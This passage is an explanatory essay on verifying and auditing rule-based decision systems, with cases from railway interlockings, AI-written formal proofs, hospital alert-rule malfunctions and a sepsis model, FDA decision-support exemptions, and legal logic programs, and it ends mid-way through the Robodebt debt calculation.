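*Formal modelling and verification of interlocking systems featuring sequential release* (Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2017) describes a small Danish-style station. Track section t10 leads to points t11, where the line splits into a main track, t12, and a side track, t20. The two tracks rejoin at points t13. The line has marker boards instead of lamps. The boards show where a train may have to stop, and the interlocking sends permission to pass them by radio. Engineers still speak of a signal at each board as open or closed.

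Route 1a takes a train from marker board mb10, just outside the station, over t10 and t11 into t12. Its row in the station's interlocking table, also called a control table, sets these conditions:

- Sections t10, t11 and t12 must be vacant.
- Points t11 must lead to t12, and points t13 must lead away from it, so that a train from the other end can't run into t12.
- The signals at mb11, mb12 and mb20 must be closed.
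- None of nine conflicting routes may be set. One of these is route 7, which takes a train out of the side track over t11 and t10 in the opposite direction.

Grasso, in a thesis on verifying safety-critical software, explains that such tables reduce to Boolean equations, each of which sets one variable from a list of conditions. The start of route 1a could look like this:

$$\textit{allocate}_{1a} := \textit{request}_{1a} \wedge \textit{vacant}_{t10} \wedge \textit{vacant}_{t11} \wedge \textit{vacant}_{t12} \wedge \neg\textit{set}_{1b} \wedge \dots \wedge \neg\textit{set}_{7}$$

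When this becomes true, the interlocking orders the points and the three other signals into position. Once detectors confirm that they have moved, another rule locks the route and opens signal mb10, which closes again when the train enters. The new Danish interlockings then free each section as soon as the train leaves it, so another train can use the track sooner. The computer evaluates all the equations in a repeating cycle and reads its inputs only at the start of each cycle.

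The rules must prevent collisions and derailments. Vu and colleagues count any two trains in the same section as a collision, even if the section is long enough for both. They count it as a derailment when a train runs over points that are in the wrong position or still moving.

### A correct trace at the wrong moment

If a signaller wants to know why mb10 opened, a trace can list every condition that held. But an interlocking also remembers things between cycles, such as which routes it has locked, so a decision can depend on a mistake several steps earlier. Suppose a programmer who wants to free track quickly adds a rule that frees a route whenever all its sections are vacant. This could happen:

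1. The interlocking locks route 1a and opens mb10 for a train waiting outside the station.
2. The train has not moved yet, so all three sections are vacant. The faulty rule frees route 1a, while mb10 stays open.
3. A signaller requests route 7. Its sections are vacant and no conflicting route is set, so the interlocking orders mb10 to close and t11 to move.
4. The train passes mb10 before the order arrives by radio, and runs onto t11 while the points are moving.

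The trace of step 3 contains no error, because every condition for route 7 was true. The trace of step 2 also looks harmless. An auditor would find the fault only by considering the steps in this order.

Engineers therefore have to show that no sequence of events can end in a collision or derailment. A state is a snapshot of every train, signal, set of points and lock. It is reachable if some sequence of events leads to it from the starting state, in which the tracks are empty and all signals are closed. An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state.

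### How decision diagrams run out of room

Model checking is an automatic search of a system's reachable states for one that violates a property. In the version based on BDDs, one diagram represents a whole set of states by returning true for exactly those states, and another represents every possible step from one state to the next. The program starts with $S_0$, which contains only the starting state, and repeats

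$$S_{i+1} = S_i \cup \mathrm{Next}(S_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Next}(S_i)$ is the set of states one step away from $S_i$. This is like forward chaining, except that each round adds states instead of statements. When a round adds nothing new, the program has found every reachable state. It then checks whether any of them is a collision or a derailment.

The obstacle is state explosion, since each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of possible states. A BDD can store an enormous set compactly if the set is regular enough, but the reachable states of a railway yard may not form such a set.

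*Model Checking Interlocking Control Tables* (Ferrari, Magnani and colleagues, 2011) investigates how large an interlocking general-purpose model checkers could handle, because few published papers gave sizes. Grasso, one of the authors, describes what appear to be the same experiments in more detail. The researchers generated random control tables with properties that were true by design, which forced the checkers to search every reachable state. They allowed 36 hours on a PC with 4 GB of memory. They tried at least three tables of each size and counted a size as too large if the checker failed on any of them.

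NuSMV, which uses BDDs, could handle about 70 equations when there was one input for every five or ten equations, and 60 to 65 when there was one for every two. SPIN, which stores states individually, could handle about 80 equations with 20 inputs, and a memory-saving option raised this to about 100 equations with 60 inputs. A medium-sized interlocking has hundreds of equations, so Ferrari and colleagues concluded that medium and large yards need specialised methods.

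These limits apply to equations that depend strongly on each other. Engineers can split many real yards into parts that hardly interact and check each part separately. But for one large real interlocking, Grasso thought the checkers could attempt only the smallest part, which had four signals, seven track sections and one set of points. Random tables may also be harder for BDDs than real tables, because engineers can use the track layout to choose a good order for the variables.

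The experiments left out NuSMV's other mode, bounded model checking, which uses a SAT solver to look for a violation within a limited number of steps. It is good at finding faults but gives no assurance about longer sequences.

### Induction on a real railway line

Vu and colleagues removed this limit with induction. Let $\varphi$ be the property that there is no collision or derailment. An SMT solver first confirms that $\varphi$ holds in the starting state. It then looks for a possible step from a safe state $s$ to an unsafe state $s'$:

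$$\varphi(s) \wedge T(s,s') \wedge \neg\varphi(s')$$

Here $T(s,s')$ means that the rules and the movement of trains allow the step from $s$ to $s'$. If no allowed step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, no sequence of any length can end in a collision or derailment, because the railway starts safe. The solver never has to list the reachable states.

The researchers' first attempts failed because the solver kept finding impossible states. In some, the middle of a train occupied a section while the section ahead was empty, so the train had no front. These states came up because the test covers every safe state, including those that no sequence of events can reach. The researchers therefore added further invariants, such as that every train has a front and a rear with no gap between them, and proved these together with $\varphi$. Guessing a wrong invariant wastes time but cannot make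 an unsafe railway pass, since the solver has to prove the added invariants as well.

They also tried a BDD-based search on the same models:

| Network | Routes | Possible states | BDD-based search | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 4 | $10^{26}$ | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Twist | 8 | $10^{39}$ | no result in 24 hours | 10 seconds |
| Mini (the station above) | 12 | $10^{37}$ | not run | 17 seconds |
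| Gadstrup–Havdrup | 33 | $10^{113}$ | not run | 4 minutes |
| Køge | 73 | $10^{332}$ | not run | 90 minutes |
| Whole line | 179 | $10^{651}$ | not run | 5.5 hours |

The last three networks are real. The whole line runs for 55 km from Roskilde to Næstved and has eight stations. Its proof needed 23 GB of memory. The researchers stopped testing a method once it had failed on a smaller network, so the BDD column ends early. Another tool, using induction with a SAT solver, finished Køge in 148 seconds but ran out of memory on the whole line.

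The researchers also planted errors in the models, and the solver usually found them fairly quickly. For each error it found, it returned a trace, which is a sequence of events that an engineer could replay. If the rules for allocating a route fail to check the protecting points, for example, the solver finds a case in which points move while a train is using them. Traces are very useful because the auditor only has to read the one sequence that shows the error. A successful proof gives the auditor no trace, only the result that no counterexample exists.

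The proof assumes that trains never pass a closed signal, and the model leaves out speeds and braking distances, so the proof doesn't cover a driver who can't stop in time. It also applies to a model of the interlocking rather than the installed software, which the researchers planned to test. An interlocking that kept every signal closed forever would also pass. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) distinguishes two kinds of property in TLA+, a language for specifying systems. "Always" properties must hold in every state, while "eventually" properties must become true at some point. Guaranteeing that trains will eventually move would require a separate proof of an "eventually" property.

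No one seems to have published a neural interlocking to compare with these results. The closest case is probably Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions, which also covered whole sequences of decisions but involved only two aircraft. If a neural network controlled Køge, which has 60 signals and 23 sets of points, the formula $T$ would have to include all the network's arithmetic.

### The B-method: from requirements to code

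The B-method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed in the 1980s, extends the proof to the program itself. Engineers begin with an abstract model with variables, invariants and operations. They then refine it in stages until a tool can translate it into a programming language such as Ada. At each stage, another tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be proved. Some require an operation to preserve the invariants, the same test Vu and colleagues gave their solver. Others require a refined operation to do only what the more abstract version allows. An automatic prover proves most of them, and people guide it through the rest.

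*25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that RATP, the Paris transport operator, began to use formal methods when computers entered its safety-critical equipment. Line 14, its first driverless metro line, opened in 1998. Its developers used B for the software that drives and protects the trains, which is a different task from interlocking. They translated more than 110,000 lines of B into 86,000 lines of Ada. Abrial reported in 2006 that this work produced 27,800 proof obligations and that people had to guide the proofs of 8.1% of them, which took 7.1 person-months. Users of the method report that later tests and service on the line revealed no bugs in the proved software.

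*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, gives figures for a later project, the driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport. The shuttle's software had 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. People had to guide only 3.3% of the proofs, and guiding them took 4.6 person-months. On both projects, the figures work out to about 15 guided proofs per person per working day.

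For New York's Canarsie line, writing the requirements in formal language took about half of the total effort, more than the proof did. The post lists 28 person-months for the requirements, 9 for refining them into Ada, 9 for guided proof and 9 for functional tests.

### What the assessor receives

An assessor needs much more than a proof. Under the European standards, the supplier presents a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence. The supplier first does a hazard analysis, listing how people could come to harm, and derives the requirements from that list. Requiring only "no collision" and "no derailment" would leave out other hazards, such as a car on a level crossing.

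The supplier must then show that the generic logic, which is the same at every station, meets these requirements. A generic proof assumes that each site's data satisfy certain conditions, so someone has to check the data separately. Vu and colleagues do this with a static checker, which compares the interlocking table with the track layout without following any sequence of events. If the row for route 1a did not list route 7 as a conflict, the checker would report that both routes use t10 and t11. Haxthausen and Østergaard, in *On the Use of Static Checking in the Verification of Interlocking Systems*, propose using such a checker for the tables instead of model checking. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) also aims to replace manual checks, but does so by automatically turning one site's data into a NuSMV model. Both methods rely on a correct track plan.

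The tools also need evidence that they work, because a faulty solver could miss a counterexample and a faulty translator could add an error after the proof is finished. One defence is to compare the output of two independently written translators. Suppliers also still test the finished system, which is expensive. *Validation process for railway interlocking systems* describes a manufacturer that reduces this cost by extracting a model of an interlocking's internal behaviour and running the planned tests on the model.

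Finally, an assessor independent of the project examines all this evidence. Requirements traceability matters more here than inference traces, and its links have to start from the hazards.

### Missing data and a false report

In March 2019, two empty trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong during a night-time test of a new signalling system. The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department found that a programming error caused the collision. When a backup computer took over, it failed to re-create the data that marked a crossover as a place where trains could conflict, so it let both trains enter. This had much the same effect as leaving route 7 out of the row for route 1a, but the data went missing only after a particular sequence of events, so a check of the original site data would not have found the fault.

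A far worse accident happened in June 2023 at Bahanaga Bazar station in the Indian state of Odisha. An express train got a green signal for the main line while the points led to a side track occupied by a goods train. More than 290 people died. The official inquiry blamed faulty changes to the signalling circuits during earlier work, which gave the interlocking a false report of the points' position. A proof of the rules could not have prevented this, because such proofs assume that the reported positions are correct, and the inference trace would have shown the points set for the main line.

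### Proofs written by AI

Language models have recently made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. A proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean checks every step of a proof with a small trusted program called a kernel, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic says verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, though that proof covered far more than the absence of crashes.

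The researchers started from 239 existing test programs, which normally feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the compiled programs would exit normally for any input under 64 MB. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, as OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also found hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed. The proofs assume a single thread and a simplified model of Linux and the processor, so they don't cover faults caused by parallel threads or hardware errors.

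The kernel has checked all 180 million lines, so an auditor needs to read only the property and the assumptions. These were easy to obtain because the existing tests already implied what the programs should do. The property was similarly easy to obtain in other successes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes the translation of 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean, where the property to prove was that each translation matched its original. AI models managed 97% without help, and people spent about two days on the hardest six statements. The company estimates that people alone would have needed two and a half years for the proofs.

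Most systems don't come with a ready-made specification, and as Wayne puts it, "To verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying and modelling the system and choosing the right assumptions.

Railways are better placed than most, because "no collision" and "no derailment" apply to every station. AI could probably do most of the guided proofs in B, and it could suggest the extra invariants that induction needs, where a bad suggestion does no harm. If AI had done all the guided proof and all the refinement into Ada for the Canarsie project, the project would still have needed 37 of its 55 person-months, most of them for the requirements.

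## Hospital alert rules: traceable logic that failed unnoticed

Hospital staff change alert rules often, and the rules get far less scrutiny than a railway interlocking, which an independent assessor examines before it goes into service. The rules run inside the electronic health record, the program clinicians use to read charts and order drugs and tests. They warn, for example, that a patient is allergic to a drug or has missed a test. Most are short if-then rules that a clinician could read, so they are a good test of how much traceability helps in daily use.

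### Four faults at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had built its own outpatient record system, with 201 active alerts, and the researchers had full access to its source code, logs and developers.

The first fault concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid gland. An alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had one in the past year. In November 2009, the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them. New patients had the new code, but their first alert wasn't due for a year, so at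 first nothing seemed wrong. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the system to outsiders when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

The researchers then plotted how often each of the 201 alerts had fired over time. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, while the reminders for other ages continued. The change log, a database that staff filled in by hand, listed no edits to this rule since 2006. A little-known automatic audit log contained edits from around the right time, but a software fault made it impossible to determine their order or dates. The researchers then had old backup tapes restored and compared the versions of the rule. Somebody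 had added two conditions, on the child's gender and smoking status, without entering any values for them to match. The system treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. An engineer may have opened the wrong rule. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without recording the change.

The third fault came from a software upgrade. A small clean-up, meant to stop variables in one routine from clashing with those in another, caused reminders to fire for the wrong patients. The chart of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and several drugs.

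The fourth alert recommended an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The rule got its list of antiplatelet drugs from a separate service. After a reboot, a database fault caused that service to return an empty list, so the alert fired even for patients already taking aspirin. Users complained almost immediately, but the teams took weeks to find the cause.

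Wright and colleagues estimated from each alert's normal rate how often it should have fired during the fault:

| Alert | Duration of fault | Estimated error | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing | Chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Graphs of firing rates |
| All reminders | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Complaints from users |
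| Antiplatelet drug | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Complaints from users |

These figures count alerts. The number of patients is much smaller because the same alert can appear every time somebody opens a chart. The study did not measure whether anyone was harmed.

The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of hospitals' clinical software, and received 29 replies. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. The most common causes were upgrades of the record system and changes to codes or data fields, with 18 mentions each. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine from ongoing testing and six from reports on how alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident. The officers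 volunteered through a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are nationally. The problem is clearly not confined to Boston, though, since a later study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, analysed 68 cases from 14 US sites.

### Why a silent rule leaves nothing to inspect

The amiodarone alert fired 23,519 times while it was faulty, and an auditor who checked those alerts would probably have found a correct trace for every one. The fault affected only patients who got no alert and so had no trace. For a patient with code 7099, the condition "takes drug 40" was false, so the system issued no alert, just as it would for someone who had never taken amiodarone. People report extra alerts because they are annoying, but a clinician who doesn't see a reminder usually has no reason to think one was due.

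A system can also record why a rule did not fire, as MYCIN did. Such a record would have listed "amiodarone: no" for a patient who was taking it, and the cause would have been easy to find. But someone would first have to pick that patient and ask about that rule. Hospital systems check hundreds of rules whenever someone opens a chart, and when a rule does not fire, that is nearly always correct.

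A rule checker like those built for expert systems could have caught the fault in the lead rule, because a condition with no values to match can never be true. The amiodarone rule would have passed unless the checker also read the hospital's drug list and found that code 40 was out of date.

Small errors in such lists can cause both false and missing alerts. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how a drug enters the body. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body. A skin cream could then trigger a warning meant for tablets, or be counted as treatment the patient already has and suppress a reminder to prescribe the tablets.

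### Testing with invented patients

To find a missing alert, testers create a case that should trigger it. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospital safety, runs such a test. A hospital enters 10 to 14 invented patients into its live record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and notes every warning. Experts designed the dangerous orders, basing most of them on real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of these orders that the system warns about or blocks. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't score well by warning about everything.

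*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, while the number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 to 1,812. Basic checks, such as those for allergies, improved from 69.8% to 85.6%. Advanced checks, which compare a drug with information such as the patient's diagnosis, age or laboratory results, improved from 29.6% to 46.1%. Hospitals that choose to take the test may care more about safety than others, so the national average was probably lower.

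It would be natural to blame the rules, but the missing warnings often exist in software the hospital has already bought. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, tested Medi-Span, a commercial set of drug rules, with every alert switched on. They compared it with the hospitals that used it in 2018:

| Type of dangerous order | Medi-Span, all alerts on | Hospitals using it, average |
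|---|---|---|
| Drug and allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug and diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug and age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All orders tested | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so Co and colleagues attribute most of the differences to how each hospital set up the rules. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and this conclusion favors their employer. But without differences in setup, it is hard to explain why hospitals with the same software score so differently. In the 2024 test, 16 hospitals in one healthcare group, all with the same record system and drug rules, scored between 26% and 89%.

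Some rules fail because the record lacks a fact they need. Many hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, for example, and a warning about harm to a fetus can't fire if the record doesn't say that the patient is pregnant. The hospitals scored high for wrong routes at least partly because some of them remove dangerous choices from the ordering menu, so nobody has to read an alert. The cancer drug vincristine, for instance, should go into a vein and never into the spinal fluid, so these hospitals offer only the vein.

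Scores have continued to improve, and Co and colleagues put recent averages at about 75%. According to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*, the share of hospitals that meet its standard for ordering systems rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. This standard is fairly lenient, because a system needs to warn about only 60% of frequent serious medication errors, according to Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025).

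### Correct alerts that nobody wants

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see, which gives hospitals a reason to leave alerts off. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers in the individual studies judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts but 0% to 95% for drug interactions, which suggests that the studies differed greatly in their alerts, patients or standards.

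Many unwanted alerts follow correctly from rules with too few conditions. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* gives the example of a reminder to screen a hospice patient for cholesterol. The trace accurately shows that the patient meets the rule's conditions for age, sex and previous screening, but the test is pointless for someone near the end of life. An extra condition would fix this, but each added condition can break when a code or a department's name changes.

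### Watching how often rules fire

Wright and colleagues recommend testing all rules after every change, including those that nobody meant to change, and monitoring how often each alert fires. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried the monitoring on five years of data from a hospital in Oregon. It used software from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of record systems. One researcher looked through graphs of 226 alerts and picked out 21 that seemed odd. Four turned out to be real malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unclear. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four:

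- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. When pharmacy staff put the real entry in its place, alerts fell from 60 or more a month to fewer than ten.
- Staff switched a flu vaccination alert off after each season and twice forgot to switch it back on.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which clinicians need for calculating chemotherapy doses, applied to a department that no longer existed in the system.
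- An alert about antiplatelet drugs at least doubled its rate on the day somebody edited it.

The last case suggests that people can't always explain how a readable rule behaves. The edit lengthened the list of drugs that suppress the alert, so the alert should have fired less often. Instead it fired more often, and neither the researchers nor the pharmacy's software specialists could explain why, or why the rate later fell again.

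Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts, a standard method from factory quality control. If an alert normally fires 100 times a month, its standard deviation is about 10, and the chart flags any month below 70 or above 130. Further tests detect slower changes, such as eight months in a row on the same side of the average. The charts suited 154 of the 226 alerts. The researcher had judged 19 of these odd-looking, and the charts flagged 18 of them, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 others, so only 29% of the flags matched the researcher's choices. Many of those choices were false alarms too, so the share of flags that lead to a real malfunction may be even lower.

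Slow declines are harder to detect than sudden stops. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (2018), Ray, McEvoy and colleagues ran six statistical methods on four alerts with known faults. Five of the methods detected the faults in the lead alert and in a vaccination alert. For the amiodarone alert, they credit only the sixth method, EDM, which compares medians. A hospital would therefore need several methods and someone to investigate their false alarms. Monitoring also can't reveal a rule that has never worked, because such a rule has no normal rate to depart from.

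These methods use only the number of alerts each rule produces per day, not the rule's logic, so they would work just as well for a neural network. The trace becomes useful once somebody knows where to look. The amiodarone repair took one day because anyone who opened the rule could see the old code.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sells a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The second, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Both versions are proprietary, and although neither is a neural network, neither produces a short list of reasons as a rule does.

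Outside researchers could still test the model by comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the first version had an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. It flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. The researchers and Epic disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objects that Epic had relied on billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version.

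Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version performed better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Staff would still have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

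The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

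Hospitals seldom have such figures for their rules. The Leapfrog test measures whether a warning appears for an invented patient, and the firing rate shows only whether something has changed. Sepsis alerts are easier to evaluate because researchers can compare them with a later outcome. A thyroid reminder would be harder to evaluate because its benefit is that somebody finds a problem earlier.

However, a model like Epic's would probably be harder to repair after a code change. If one of its many inputs disappeared unnoticed, the scores might shift a little for many patients, and the model would have no line containing an obviously outdated "40". Co and colleagues expect AI-based decision support to vary even more between hospitals than rules do, because its performance also depends on local data and can drift over time.

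Neural networks may predict sepsis more accurately. Wong and colleagues note that the second version's results are generally below those reported for several leading models, including COMPOSER, which uses deep learning. But those models were tested on different patients, so the comparison is only a rough one.

### When US law exempts software that explains itself

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to exempt some decision support from the legal definition of a device. Software that qualifies doesn't need FDA review before it goes on sale, as the law firm Frier Levitt explains. It has to meet four criteria:

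1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices, or patterns from equipment that records signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

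The fourth criterion nearly gives systems with inference traces a legal advantage. The amiodarone alert could meet it by displaying the prescription date, the missing test and the guideline behind the rule. A physician could check all three in a minute. A neural network that estimates a 31% risk of sepsis has no such list to display. Its developer can describe the inputs, the training data and the test results, but these help a physician judge the model in general more than its advice about one patient.

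However, the law does not mention rules or networks. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA asked developers for a plain-language account of the software's logic, data and validation, which a network's developer can also supply. Some of its conditions were strict for every kind of software. The FDA treated a program as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a set of options, or if it was meant for urgent decisions. A rule that raises an alarm for sepsis would not be exempt, however clear its trace, because the decision is urgent. A rule that interprets the signal from a heart monitor would fail the exemption's first criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the FDA had added conditions arguably absent from the Act.

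The FDA replaced this guidance on January 6, 2026. The agency now plans to ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports the same approach for some software that makes predictions. Under this approach, called enforcement discretion, the software may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to apply the usual requirements. Urgent uses or unvalidated data can still bring software under FDA oversight, according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

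The head of the FDA presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the text never specifically mentions AI. The revision therefore gives rule-based systems no formal preference. These systems still meet the fourth criterion more easily in practice, though enforcement discretion for single recommendations and predictions probably narrows their advantage.

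The fourth criterion also applies only to recommendations that the software makes. The Boston amiodarone alert would probably have met all four criteria throughout the 39 months when it failed to fire for new patients. An FDA review before sale would not have caught the fault either, because the drug code changed only after the rule was in use.

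## Benefit and citizenship rules: when a correct trace leads to an unlawful decision

A hospital can choose its own alert rules, but a benefits agency's program has to reach the decision that the law requires. Rule-based systems ought to suit this task because much legislation already consists of conditions and conclusions. A programmer can follow its wording closely, and an official can cite the section behind each step.

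### A citizenship law written as Horn clauses

In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result. The researchers chose this Act partly because it was new, so no court decisions yet complicated its meaning, and because it depends mostly on concrete matters such as where and when a person was born.

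Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent is, at the time of the birth, a British citizen or settled in the country. As Horn clauses this becomes two rules, one for each kind of parent. The first is roughly

$$\textit{acquires}(x,d) \leftarrow \textit{bornInUK}(x) \wedge \textit{bornOn}(x,d) \wedge \textit{inForce}(d) \wedge \textit{parent}(z,x) \wedge \textit{citizen}(z,d)$$

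Here $x$ is the child, $d$ is the date of birth and $z$ is a parent. Under another rule, anyone who has acquired citizenship is still a citizen on later dates, unless they have died, renounced it or lost it.

The program works backwards from a question, such as whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. It asks when and where Peter was born, then who his father is. As in MYCIN, the user can type "why" to ask the reason for a prompt and "how" to see the proof of an answer, traced back to the facts the user entered.

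The proof therefore also serves as an explanation, and it goes further than MYCIN's explanations because most of the rules are based on a section of an Act of Parliament. By December 1983, about 150 of the Act's roughly 500 rules were running on a small microcomputer. The researchers tested them on a limited number of real and invented people and never intended the program for official use.

### Vague terms, exceptions and abandoned babies

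The Act does not define some conditions, such as being of good character. The program assumed that these were met and included the assumption in its answer, concluding that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where the Act lets a minister extend a time limit in special circumstances, the researchers wrote a second rule with the minister's decision as a condition. In both cases a person still has to make the judgement, and the trace shows where that judgement is needed.

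Exceptions were harder, as in section 11, which gives citizenship to one group of people and then excludes some of them. The researchers made the general rule apply only if the exclusion did not, and checked this using negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it. This is reasonable only if the program has all the relevant facts and law, and Sergot and colleagues note that it is hard to be sure one has found all the relevant law.

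The same method fails for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then treats the contrary as shown and fails to recognise the baby as a citizen. This is the opposite of what the Act intends, even though every step follows from the rules as written. The researchers fixed this by requiring positive information that both parents had been identified and did not qualify.

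This work also exposed gaps in the Act. If someone later identifies the baby's parents and neither qualifies, the reason for treating the baby as a citizen disappears, but the Act has no provision for withdrawing citizenship. It also doesn't specify when such a baby becomes a citizen, so the researchers chose the day of discovery.

The researchers repeatedly had to change earlier rules when they reached later sections. For example, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate when its parents married. Whether someone was a parent therefore depended on the date, so the researchers had to change every rule that mentioned parents. They accepted that they could check what followed from their rules, but that "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

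### Robodebt: a simple calculation on a false premise

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided the year's pay by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

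Let $Y$ be the year's pay, $r_t$ the income reported for fortnight $t$, and $B(y)$ the benefit due to someone who earns $y$ in a fortnight. The asserted debt for a fortnight on benefits was then

$$D_t = B(r_t) - B\!\left(\frac{Y}{26}\right) \quad \text{if } \frac{Y}{26} > r_t$$

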